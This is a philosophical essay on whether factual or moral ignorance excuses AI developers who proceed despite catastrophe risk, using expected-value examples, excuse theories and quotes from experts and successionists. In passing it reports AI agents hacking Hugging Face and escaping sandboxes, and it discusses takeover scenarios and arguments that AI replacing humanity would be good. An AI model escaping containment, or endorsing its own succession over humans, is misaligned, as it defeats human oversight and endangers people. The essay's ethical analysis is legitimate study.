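# Moral and Factual Ignorance as Excuses for AI Developers Who Discount Catastrophe

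## Factual and moral mistakes about AI catastrophe

In moral philosophy, an excuse is something that removes or reduces the blame a person deserves for a wrong act. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about when ignorance should count as an excuse. Much of the recent argument concerns the difference between being wrong about a fact, such as what is in a cup, and having the facts right but being wrong about morality.

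People who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can make factual or moral mistakes about catastrophe. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with a statement, signed by many prominent AI scientists in May 2023, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some developers go ahead because they think such a catastrophe is very unlikely. Others accept that it may well happen, but don't think it would be especially bad, or think the risk is worth taking. If they are all wrong but sincere, do they deserve the same blame?

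### Excuses and justifications

J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) distinguishes justifications from excuses. The accused can admit to an act and justify it by arguing that it was good or at least permissible, or admit that the act was bad and excuse it by arguing that full responsibility for it lies elsewhere. In Austin's example, someone accused of dropping a tea-tray could offer "an emotional storm was about to break out" as a justification or "there was a wasp" as an excuse.

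Pressure from other people can justify an act or merely excuse it. Sliwa, in *The Power of Excuses*, imagines a villain who will kill her child unless she compliments his hideous sweater. She has every right to lie, so there is nothing to excuse. In another of Sliwa's cases, the police frighten a witness into giving false testimony, which sends an innocent person to prison. The threats are serious, but less so than years in prison, so the witness acts wrongly. The intimidation may still be an excuse.

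An excuse therefore presupposes a wrong act and changes how blameworthy the person is for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats blameworthiness as eligibility for blame because of something the person has done. This is separate from legal liability and from whether blaming them would do any good. An excuse can remove blameworthiness entirely (a full excuse) or reduce it (a partial excuse).

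### Anne, Carl and the cyanide

The standard example of ignorance as an excuse is an accidental poisoning. In the version that Harman (2011) discusses in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing it is sugar. If nothing about the powder or the bowl would have made a careful person suspicious, Anne is not to blame for this belief. She also seems blameless for poisoning Bill, even though it was wrong. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, find little disagreement among philosophers that a blameless factual mistake excuses.

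The supposition about Anne's belief matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Fernando Rudy-Hiller describes a man, John, who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John never read a conspicuous warning sign above the button, he may be to blame for his ignorance, and through it for Mary's injury. He would have neglected what philosophers call procedural epistemic obligations, which are duties to ask, check, stop and think, and listen to objections.

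Carl, unlike Anne, knows that the powder is cyanide and knows what cyanide does. He puts it in Bill's coffee anyway because he thinks that poisoning Bill is permissible. His mistake is moral rather than factual. It is hard to picture him without suspecting malice, or at least a failure to think, but a fair comparison has to suppose that he came by his moral view as innocently as Anne came by her belief that the powder was sugar.

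In *Moral and Factual Ignorance*, Hartford (2019) describes two versions of a case in which Ned never tips in a country where service staff depend on tips for their living. In the first, he has never heard of the custom, and tipping would be an insult in his home country. In the second, he knows about the custom but sees no moral reason to tip and thinks he is being shrewd. Assuming that not tipping is wrong, Ned makes a mistake in both versions and the staff lose the same income, but his mistake comes from factual ignorance in the first and moral ignorance in the second.

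Ignorance here means lacking a true belief or holding a false one. Factual ignorance concerns how the world is, while moral ignorance concerns what is right, wrong or valuable and occurs despite knowing the relevant facts. This use of "ignorance" is wider than the everyday one, since it includes a developer who has read everything on AI risk and skillfully defends a false conclusion.

In another version of Harman's poisoning case, Alice thinks the powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and spoons it into Bob's coffee anyway. She does not know that it is cyanide, but she is plainly to blame because she knowingly took an even chance of poisoning him. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025), which follows the philosopher Rik Peels, likewise reserves the full excuse for people who disbelieve the truth or have never considered it. Those who have considered it and suspended judgement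 get a partial excuse at most. No AI developer knows that a catastrophe will happen, but that alone does not excuse them. Whether they have an excuse depends on how likely they thought a catastrophe was and what they thought that likelihood permitted.

### Three developers with one rule

Picture three developers, each deciding whether to build the same powerful AI system. Let p be the chance that it causes a catastrophe, L the badness of that catastrophe, and B the benefit if all goes well. Each developer follows the same rule and proceeds if

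p × L < (1 − p) × B

The left side is the expected loss and the right side is the expected benefit. Suppose the correct values are p = 0.2, L = 1000 and B = 1, so that a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as success would be good. The expected loss is then 200 and the expected benefit is 0.8, so the developers should stop.

All three developers proceed. The first, the doubter, agrees about how bad a catastrophe would be but puts its chance at one in ten thousand. The second, the successionist, finds AI succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the dominant or only intelligent life, acceptable or good. The successionist accepts the 20% chance of catastrophe but sets its badness at zero. The third, the risk-accepter, also accepts the 20% chance but thinks a catastrophe would be only three times as bad as success would be good.

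| | p | L | Expected loss | Expected benefit | Decision | Decision once p is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.2 | 1000 | 200 | 0.8 | Stop | Stop |
| Doubter | 0.0001 | 1000 | 0.1 | about 1 | Proceed | Stop |
| Successionist | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Proceed | Proceed |
| Risk-accepter | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Proceed | Proceed |

Correcting p stops only the doubter, because the other two already had the right figure. Stopping them would require changing their minds about L.

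Rearranged, the rule is to proceed whenever p is below B / (L + B), so evidence about risk can change a developer's decision only by moving p across that limit. For the doubter, with L at 1000, the limit is 1/1001, or about one in a thousand. A 1% chance would therefore be reason enough for the doubter to stop, and evidence for a figure as high as 20% is unnecessary. The risk-accepter's limit is 0.25. Learning that the true chance was 30% would stop this developer too, because the expected loss would rise to 0.9 and the expected benefit would fall to 0.7. The successionist's limit is 1, so no estimate short of certainty would make a difference.

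These numbers are illustrative. Nobody can measure L, and estimates of p (often called "P(doom)") vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The "correct" p in the example is the chance that the evidence supports when the developers decide, so a developer who goes ahead at 20% has acted wrongly even if no catastrophe follows. The rule is also crude, since it adds up gains and losses without accounting for who bears the risk or whether they agreed to it.

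The split between p and L also appears outside this rule. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern, 2018) defines degrees of blameworthiness relative to a probability over causal models, which describe what causes what, and a utility function, which scores the outcomes. In these terms, the doubter has the wrong probability, while the successionist and the risk-accepter have the wrong utilities.

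### Developers who make both mistakes

Real developers make both types of mistake. Suppose a developer puts the probability of catastrophe, p, at 0.01 and the loss, L, at 50. The expected loss is then 0.5 against a benefit of 0.99, so the developer proceeds. Correcting either figure alone would raise the expected loss to 10, which is enough to stop, so the decision to proceed depends on both mistakes.

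Another developer combines the doubter's p of 0.0001 with the risk-accepter's L of 3. Correcting p alone gives an expected loss of 0.6 against an expected gain of 0.8, so the developer still proceeds. Correcting L alone gives a loss of 0.1 against a gain of about 1, and the developer proceeds again. The developer would stop only if both were corrected.

Philosophers distinguish between acting *from* ignorance, where the person would have acted differently had they known better, and acting merely *in* ignorance, where they would have done the same thing anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, it is usually assumed that only the first can excuse. The pure doubter acts from factual ignorance. The second mixed developer really did think the risk was negligible, but would have gone ahead even if it were 20%, so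 the factual mistake alone does not excuse the decision. Any excuse for this developer must also cover the moral mistake.

Public arguments about AI risk also mix factual and moral claims. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments into chains of steps. One chain, which appears seven times among six speakers, runs from AI matching human abilities, to humans becoming a "biological bottleneck", to AI taking over the dominant role on Earth. Nearly every step is a prediction, but "bottleneck" suggests a view of what humans are for. Another chain begins with the claim that advanced AI could wipe out all intelligent life, and with it all consciousness, and ends with the judgement that this would be a moral disaster. A listener could accept either the prediction or the judgement while rejecting the other.

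### Factual beliefs that look like moral ones

Treating L as the moral number is a simplification, because a view about how bad something would be often depends on a view about what it would be like. In *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, Arpaly uses "morally relevant factual beliefs" to mean factual beliefs on which a moral conclusion rests. One of her examples is the belief that children benefit from corporal punishment. People cite it in moral arguments, but it is a factual claim that evidence can show to be false.

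The belief that future AI will be conscious is of this kind. One successionist might set L at zero because they believe the machines that replace humanity will have rich conscious lives, and might be horrified to learn that the machines would feel nothing. If the machines would in fact feel nothing, this developer's zero comes from a factual mistake. Another successionist might set L at zero without caring whether the machines feel anything, so no discovery about machine consciousness would change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes call the first sort of moral error "impure", because it stems from a factual error, and the second "pure". The three developers in the table are pure cases by stipulation. To classify a real person, one would have to ask which facts, if any, would change their value for L.

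Arpaly adds that many morally relevant factual beliefs do not excuse. Some would not justify the act even if they were true. People once defended pogroms by claiming that a Jewish organisation had killed a Tsar, but that would not have justified killing a single child. Others are what she calls cover beliefs, which do not motivate the action, and a person who has to give one up quickly finds another. If a developer cites machine consciousness, loses the argument, and carries on building for a new reason, the belief about consciousness was never why they went ahead.

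Suppose that all three developers are sincere, meaning that each really holds the belief in question and acts on it. Sincerity in this sense is weaker than what Arpaly calls honesty. For her, a mistake is honest only if it does not come from culpable conduct, self-deception or some other motivated irrationality. The doubter might sincerely believe the risk is tiny because a larger one would be bad for business, but that belief would not be blameless.

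### Why all three must be in the wrong

A developer needs an excuse only if proceeding is wrong. The successionist is justified if nothing of value would be lost, the risk-accepter if they have weighed the gamble correctly, and the doubter if their estimate is sound. Setting L at 1000 assumes, without proving, that the two moral views are mistaken, so that we can ask what would follow about blame.

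*Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out several senses of "wrong" that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong were the person's factual beliefs true. The doubter's act is not wrong in this sense, because the rule would permit the doubter to proceed if the chance of catastrophe really were one in ten thousand. The successionist has the facts right, so the successionist's act is wrong in this sense.

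Some philosophers hold that a person who justifiably believes they ought to do something cannot have an obligation to do otherwise. Alvarez and Littlejohn point out that ignorance would then be a "crypto-justification", a justification in disguise, and there would be nothing to excuse. They reject that view and report that their opponents in the dispute over moral ignorance do too. Both sides hold that ignorance doesn't change the obligation, and they disagree only about blame.

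### The parity thesis and the asymmetry thesis

Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, starts from the principle that a person who acts from ignorance is culpable for the act only if they are culpable for the ignorance. He holds that this principle covers moral as well as factual ignorance. This leads to the parity thesis, which says that blameless moral ignorance excuses just as blameless factual ignorance does.

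Alvarez and Littlejohn defend the opposing view, the asymmetry thesis, which holds that blameless factual ignorance excuses in a way that moral ignorance does not. Hartford reports that, on many prominent accounts, moral ignorance never excuses. Alvarez and Littlejohn make the weaker claim that some mistakes do "little to nothing" to excuse bad behaviour.

The two camps agree about Anne but disagree about Carl, even supposing he came by his view innocently. Likewise, if all three developers formed their beliefs blamelessly, the parity thesis excuses them all, while the asymmetry thesis excuses only the doubter. Neither thesis excuses a doubter who dismissed the evidence, since both make the factual excuse depend on how the person came to be mistaken. On the parity thesis, a successionist who listened carefully to every objection could therefore deserve less blame than a doubter who never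 looked into the risk.

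## Developers who think catastrophe unlikely, and when a factual mistake excuses

The doubter's one in ten thousand is an invented figure, but some of the best-known people in AI put the risk lower still.

### What LeCun, Huang and Ng say

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply worried about AI. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was just as calm about recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".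 He called such incidents "totally preventable".

LeCun gave more of his reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to a Korean news story by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current systems are not clever enough to control humanity. He thinks that outside mathematics and software, they mostly reproduce what people already know. He expects AI to advance gradually in many fields, so he rules out the sudden arrival of a machine that could dominate us. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

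Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the AI industry runs on. Hong (2026) reports in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* that Huang put the chance that the world will end by 2030 at 0%. He accepts that AI safety is a legitimate concern but regards it as mainly an engineering problem, and wants companies to assign engineers to it. Huang told the podcast host Ezra Klein that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026) adds in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself calls such estimates a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate precise odds.

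Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and the education company Coursera, considers the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng put the chance of extinction at about one in 10 million over a century when he spoke to a US Senate forum in 2023. Around the same time, he sought out people who were worried and asked them how AI could cause extinction. They mentioned terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon, and AI driving humans extinct by accident, as humans have done to other species. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter to readers of The Batch, Ng called these arguments "frustratingly vague". He conceded that he could not prove them wrong, but said he also could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to wipe us out.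 Some staff at the leading labs seem to agree with him. Linford (2026), in *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks*, citing the BBC, says that insiders at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind also called the warnings vague.

Huang's estimate of zero covers only the years to 2030, while Ng's estimate of one in 10 million covers a century. Both concern the end of humanity or of the world, and a developer could think that almost impossible while still expecting a disaster that kills millions. An estimate used to justify building a system has to cover every catastrophe the system might cause.

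Other experts think the risk is far higher than Ng does. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. That is more than a million times Ng's figure, for a period one-tenth as long. The statements above don't prove that LeCun, Huang or Ng is wrong, whereas the doubter is stipulated to be wrong.

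### The factual claims behind a low estimate

The dismissals rest mostly on three claims about the world: that people will keep control of AI systems, that progress will be gradual enough to give warning, and that people can correct failures in time. Critics dispute all of them. Axios describes the past year's advances in autonomy, in hacking and in AI's ability to speed up AI research as "breathtaking leaps". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, fears a rapid cycle of AI self-improvement. He expects that without more robust alignment, people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

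A developer can reach a very low estimate of the chance of catastrophe by being moderately confident that each step towards it won't happen. Suppose the developer thinks a catastrophe would require sudden progress, a loss of control and a failure that nobody can repair. If the developer gives these steps chances of 1 in 20, 1 in 20 and 1 in 25, multiplying them produces 1 in 10,000.

Multiplying the chances gives the right total only if each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. Sudden progress would probably make AI harder to control and leave less time for repairs. If it raised the chance of losing control to 1 in 4, and the chance that the failure was then beyond repair to 1 in 2, the total would be 1 in 160. That is more than six times the limit of about 1 in 1,000 at which the doubter ought to stop. Someone could overlook this connection between the chances without holding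 any false moral belief.

### What the false belief would have to permit

Rosen's principle is that when people are to blame for acting from ignorance, it is because they are to blame for the ignorance. Rosen calls this derivative responsibility and gives the example of a hotel guest who takes a drug, goes berserk and wrecks the room. If the guest is to blame for the damage, it is because they are to blame for taking the drug. Harman's Alice, who thinks the powder is as likely to be cyanide as sugar, is a counterexample to this principle.

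This doesn't fit Alice, who is directly to blame, however she came to be unsure. Harman notes that Rosen later accepted this and granted that ignorance like Alice's does not excuse at all.

Unlike Alice, Anne has a false belief. If the powder had been sugar, as she believed, there would have been nothing wrong with putting it in the coffee. Harman therefore proposes a weaker principle. When someone acts wrongly while holding a false belief, and the act would have been permissible had the belief been true, they are to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the belief. Harman does not endorse even this principle. She says only that the cases support it better than they support Rosen's, on which he built a far more sweeping theory of blame.

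A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand passes this test, because the rule permits proceeding at that level of risk. Such a developer can be blamed only for how they arrived at the estimate.

Suppose a developer says that a catastrophe is "only 2 per cent likely" when the evidence supports 20%. This developer has also underestimated the risk, perhaps innocently. But even if the 2% estimate were correct, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 1000 = 20, against an expected benefit of 0.98, and proceeding would still be wrong. The false belief therefore does not excuse the developer. Similarly, if Alice had thought there was a one in fifty chance that the powder was cyanide, when the true odds were even, she would still be to blame for taking the chance.

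The developer might answer that a 2% risk is worth taking. Under the rule, with the benefit B at 1, it is worth taking only if a catastrophe is less than 49 times as bad as success is good. That is a moral judgement, which no study of AI systems could establish. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Whether 2% is acceptable for AI depends on what makes a risk acceptable in general, including whether the people exposed to it have any say. The excuse "It is only 2 per cent likely" therefore needs, besides the factual estimate, the moral premise that people may impose a 2% risk of catastrophe on others.

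The lower a developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, the weaker the moral premise needed to justify going ahead, though any estimate above zero requires one. At Ng's estimate of one in 10 million, the rule permits going ahead unless a catastrophe is about 10 million times as bad as success is good. Most people would probably accept that it isn't that bad, though someone who counts every future generation lost to extinction might not.

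One of the mixed developers put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and its badness at 50. This developer would have stopped on learning that the true chance was 20%, and so acted from factual ignorance in the sense that usually matters for excuses. But the developer fails Harman's test, because even if the chance had been 1%, the correct badness of 1000 would have given an expected loss of 10, and proceeding would still have been wrong. So a factual mistake can make the difference to what someone does without being enough to excuse it, and this developer also needs an excuse for the moral mistake.

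Some common replies to AI warnings fail the test even if they are true. Huang complains that nobody has a scientific basis for a 10% estimate, and Hinton says something close to this about his own figures. But the fact that nobody can calculate the odds doesn't justify assuming they are low.

The same goes for LeCun's claim that accidents are preventable. A developer who relies on it has to believe that someone will prevent them, but LeCun himself says the people responsible for the Hugging Face incident built bad sandboxes. His comparison with jets also depends on having proper safety standards. These claims could support a developer's low estimate of the risk if the developer has such standards in place, but they give little support if the developer only knows that such standards are possible.

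### Disbelieving, suspending judgement and never having thought about it

Harman's test asks about the content of a belief. Peels instead looks at the person's attitude to the truth they are missing. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* sets out the four kinds of ignorance that he distinguishes:

| Kind of ignorance | Attitude to a true proposition | Developer for whom "this system carries a serious risk" is true |
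|---|---|---|
| Disbelieving | Believes it is false | Is convinced that the risk is negligible |
| Suspending | Has considered it and formed no belief either way | Thinks nobody can tell |
| Deep | Has no attitude to it at all | Has never thought about the matter |
| Warrantless | Believes it but does not know it | Believes it on a lucky guess |

Only disbelieving and deep ignorance can excuse fully. Peels illustrates this with a father who gives his daughter a piece of chocolate. In one version, a maniac has poisoned it and the father has no reason to suspect it, so he is blameless. In another, he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he sees that the bar is open, but he remembers that the family often leaves bars half eaten and gives it to her anyway. Peels thinks the father is reckless and to blame, though less than if he had known about the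 poison.

The doubter has disbelieving ignorance. Deep ignorance is hardly possible for anyone in the industry by late 2026. By then, one researcher's resignation post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives had reached 150 million views, by Constantin's count. The remaining kind of developer is like the father who heard the news, and says that the experts disagree, the numbers are guesses and nobody can tell. This position sounds more modest than the doubter's but offers a weaker excuse.

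*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* turns this into a logic. Logicians often define ignorance as not knowing whether something is true, but that definition includes people who have suspended judgement. The paper instead uses an operator, I, for fully excusable ignorance. It is defined over "worlds", each a way that things might be:

Iφ is true in a world if φ is true there but in no other world that the person considers possible.

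A proposition can also be neither true nor false in a world, which means the person has not considered it. In the first chocolate case, the father considers no world in which the bar is poisoned, so he is excusably ignorant. After the news he considers at least one, so the operator no longer applies. The paper also models public announcements and shows how they can make excusable ignorance inexcusable.

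How the result applies to AI depends on which proposition we substitute for φ. Suppose a catastrophe will in fact happen, and let φ be "this system will cause a catastrophe". Then even the doubter lacks a full excuse, because someone who gives φ one chance in ten thousand still considers it possible. On this reading, only a person as certain as Huang sounds about 2030 would be fully excused, which seems too strict. People take tiny risks whenever they drive or cook for guests, and we don't usually blame them if they are unlucky.

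It makes more sense to let φ be "the evidence supports a 20% chance of catastrophe". The doubter is then excusably ignorant if they rule out that the critics are right. Few thoughtful people would be so sure. Suppose the doubter allows a 5% chance that the true figure is 20%, and otherwise stands by one in ten thousand. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.01

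This is about 1%, ten times the limit at which the doubter should stop. To stay under the limit, the doubter can give the critics no more than about a 0.45% chance of being right. That takes a lot of confidence when two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree. A developer who says the risk is tiny but admits that the critics "might have a point" may already give them enough credence to make proceeding wrong by the developer's own standards.

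Peels's scheme also seems to favor closed-minded developers, since one who refuses to consider the possibility of catastrophe has a better claim to a full excuse than one who gives it some weight. The logic cannot correct for this by itself, because it assumes that the ignorance it represents already meets Peels's conditions for an excuse and includes no test of how the person became so sure.

### Would someone who cared still believe it?

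Arpaly offers such a test. She calls a belief dishonest to the extent that the person would not have had it if they had cared about the right things, whether because they would never have formed it or because they would have given it up. Dishonest beliefs do not excuse, because they come from ill will or a lack of good will.

Often, someone who cared more would have double-checked or collected evidence. But Arpaly thinks a belief can be dishonest even when no research was needed. She recalls a man who said he did not believe that catcalls upset women, since no study had shown it. Another man asked whether we need a study to show that men don't like being punched in the face. If the first man had cared about women's wellbeing, he would already have noticed the evidence.

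A factual mistake may also stop excusing someone as his surroundings change. Arpaly's Solomon grows up in a remote farming community where he never reads a book by a woman or discusses science, mathematics or philosophy with one. He believes that women are worse than men at abstract thinking, and at first this may be an honest mistake. Then he moves to a modern university and meets female professors and students. If he keeps his belief, it sooner or later becomes prejudice, which Arpaly argues does not excuse him.

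The doubter's position can change in the same way. Someone who concluded years ago that AI would stay controllable, when the systems could barely hold a conversation, may have made an honest mistake. By late 2026 AI agents have hacked a company's systems on their own, and a doubter who cared about the people at risk would ask whether the old conclusion still holds. Ng's search for worried people in 2023 is the sort of enquiry such a doubter would make. Constantin observes that Ng's wording has hardly changed in three years, though we can't tell from that alone whether he has looked again.

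The comparison with Solomon is limited because he meets people who directly refute his belief, whereas nobody can observe a future catastrophe, and a reasonable person can explain recent incidents in more than one way. LeCun's explanation, that the sandboxes were badly built, can at least be tested. If he is right, good sandboxes should stop the escapes. A doubter who accepted this explanation, saw agents escape from well-built sandboxes and then just blamed something else would be more like Solomon after several years at the university.

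Getting a hard question wrong is not a sign of indifference. Harman (2017), in *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?*, describes Emily, an engineer trying to rescue ten people from a collapsed building. She has all the information she needs to find a plan that would save everyone, but the reasoning is difficult. She thinks carefully until any more delay would use up the oxygen, then carries out a plan that saves nine. Harman thinks Emily is clearly blameless for the tenth death, even though it was avoidable. A developer could likewise have all the evidence for a 20% risk of catastrophe and fail to reach that conclusion. But Emily stopped thinking because waiting would have killed everyone, and a developer who chooses the launch date usually has more time to think.

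Arpaly thinks even irrational beliefs can excuse, when they are what she calls honest illusions. A person who has never heard of the gambler's fallacy may believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely. This is bad reasoning, but it reveals nothing about what they care about. The same might be true of the doubter who multiplied three probabilities without noticing that they depend on one another, but not if a colleague had pointed out the error and the doubter had not bothered to redo the calculation.

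A mistake that comes from trusting an expert can also be honest. Arpaly describes a mother who discourages her daughter from studying abstract subjects because a reputable doctor told her it would damage the girl's reproductive organs. A junior engineer who relies on LeCun is in some ways like her. But the mother had only one expert opinion, while the engineer can easily find out that Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun. Picking the expert whose view lets the work continue, without asking why the others are worried, is harder to reconcile with concern for the people at risk.

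Financial interest is a reason to suspect both sides. Hong notes that demand for AI has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world, while Huang accuses those who warn of doom of having "ulterior reasons". In another letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng lists what people can gain from such warnings, including attention, investment and rules that burden their competitors. He adds that people who have taken a public position feel pressure to stay consistent with it. Doubters must feel that pressure too. Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and Arpaly's test does not treat an interest as proof, since a person who cared could still hold a convenient belief.

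### When the reasons keep changing

The doubter's low estimate might also be a cover belief, in Arpaly's sense. She describes a Spanish nationalist who insisted that Catalan is only a dialect of Spanish, and seemed to think that this made it wrong to encourage Catalan culture. Arpaly suspects that if the woman had been forced to give up the claim, she would have found another dubious reason to discourage that culture. Even a true belief can be a cover, so a doubter could be right that progress will be gradual but be going ahead for a different reason.

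One way to detect a cover belief is to see what happens to the estimate when one of the assumptions behind it proves false. The doubter's estimate of 1 in 10,000 came from multiplying 1 in 20, 1 in 20 and 1 in 25. Suppose progress turns out to be sudden, which the doubter had given a 1 in 20 chance. That figure becomes 1, and the total rises to 1 in 500 even if the other two figures stay the same. This is twice the limit, so an honest doubter should now stop, or at least pause to look for evidence that would lower the other figures.

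Such evidence may exist, and people are entitled to new arguments. It is suspicious, though, when a developer keeps returning to an estimate of one in ten thousand, with a new argument each time the last one fails. The developer may sincerely believe each argument while making it. But something other than the estimate keeps the project going, and we would need to know what it is to judge the developer. It could be money, ambition, or a belief that the loss of humanity would not matter very much.

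## Developers who would accept AI replacing humanity

Some people in AI say openly that they could accept the loss of humanity if something better replaced it, so their view usually combines a moral belief with predictions about what AI will be like.

### Page, Sutton, Verdon and Faggella

In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page argued to Elon Musk that we should let digital minds take over. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of "speciesism", a word that likens a preference for one's own species to racism. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page describing digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Sigal Samuel, who recounts the quarrel in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), thinks the view has gained ground among technologists since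 2015.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told the Wall Street Journal that there is nothing "sacred" about humankind. He said that most species go extinct, and that if humans were really holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". He compares creating AI to having a child, and doubts that a parent would want a button to turn the child off. Landymore points out that Sutton does not make the decisions at a big technology company.

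The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so he does not care whether minds run on living cells or on machines.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor" to humanity. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York. Samuel attended, and the guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher at one of the major AI companies told her that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because the AIs had been trained on human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them.

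Not everyone at the symposium agreed with Faggella. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool, and some guests hoped to merge with AI rather than be replaced by it.

### Musk's bootloader and talk of a handover

Musk may have moved towards Page's view. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) collects reactions to the post. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read it much the same way. But Musk did not say that humans should disappear, and someone could be proud that our species had launched superintelligence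 and still want people to go on living.

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a different idea that she kept hearing after she moved to San Francisco, a "handover" in which people survive in comfort but let AI decide the direction of civilisation. One man who builds AI at a big lab told her that this was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived. He most feared that everyone would die. He expects AI to become dominant, but unlike the successionist in our table, he would count human extinction as a terrible loss.

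Others look forward to a handover. Forethought, a research organisation, has published an essay arguing that we should aim to hand over important decisions to AI in the right way and worry mainly about doing it in the wrong way. Some people want humans to turn into something else. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) gives the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that we can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. People who hope to become digital beings may strongly object to unrelated AIs taking their place.

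Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. The research group AI Impacts has asked thousands of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similar, and its *FAQ* gives a median answer of 5% for 2023. But a researcher who answers 5% could think extinction would be terrible or no loss at all.

Observers who have met successionists mostly think there are few of them. Teslo overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced us, but she doubts this view is common. David Shapiro, who used to hold it, calls its supporters a "growing, but still small, chorus" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told the Wall Street Journal that successionists are few but hold very influential positions.

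### The argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a careful case for this view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and joy, and that we can leave out many human failings. Evolution shaped us to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we cannot have and treat one another cruelly. Artificial minds could be wise, caring and "eternally healthy".

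Shiller's moral argument begins with our duties to later generations. Most people think it is wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving our descendants a much hotter planet. But large policies affect which children are born, so many of the people living on that planet would not have existed if we had acted differently. If their lives are worth living, we have not made them worse off. Shiller infers that polluting must be wrong because it means choosing a future with less wellbeing over one with more. If so, we also have a reason to choose a future with much more wellbeing when it would require little sacrifice from us, even if different beings would live in it. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.

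Land, energy and materials are limited. If artificial minds could use them to live far better lives than humans can, the principle favours making the next generations artificial. Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction, though he leaves open whether this is an obligation or just the "good and decent thing" to do. He considers the objection that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth, and answers that we could make artificial minds imperfect too.

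Shiller's argument and the statements by Page, Sutton and others rely on several different premises:

| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| The value of a mind does not depend on its species | Moral |
| The AI that replaces us will be conscious | Factual |
| It will live better than humans do | Factual, given a standard for a good life |
| It will carry on what people value | Factual, given what people value |
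| It will make better use of limited resources | Factual, given the same standards |
| We should choose a future with better lives if it costs us little | Moral |
| People alive now have no special claim to continue, and nobody needs their consent | Moral |
| Replacement is inevitable, so we should welcome it | Mixed |

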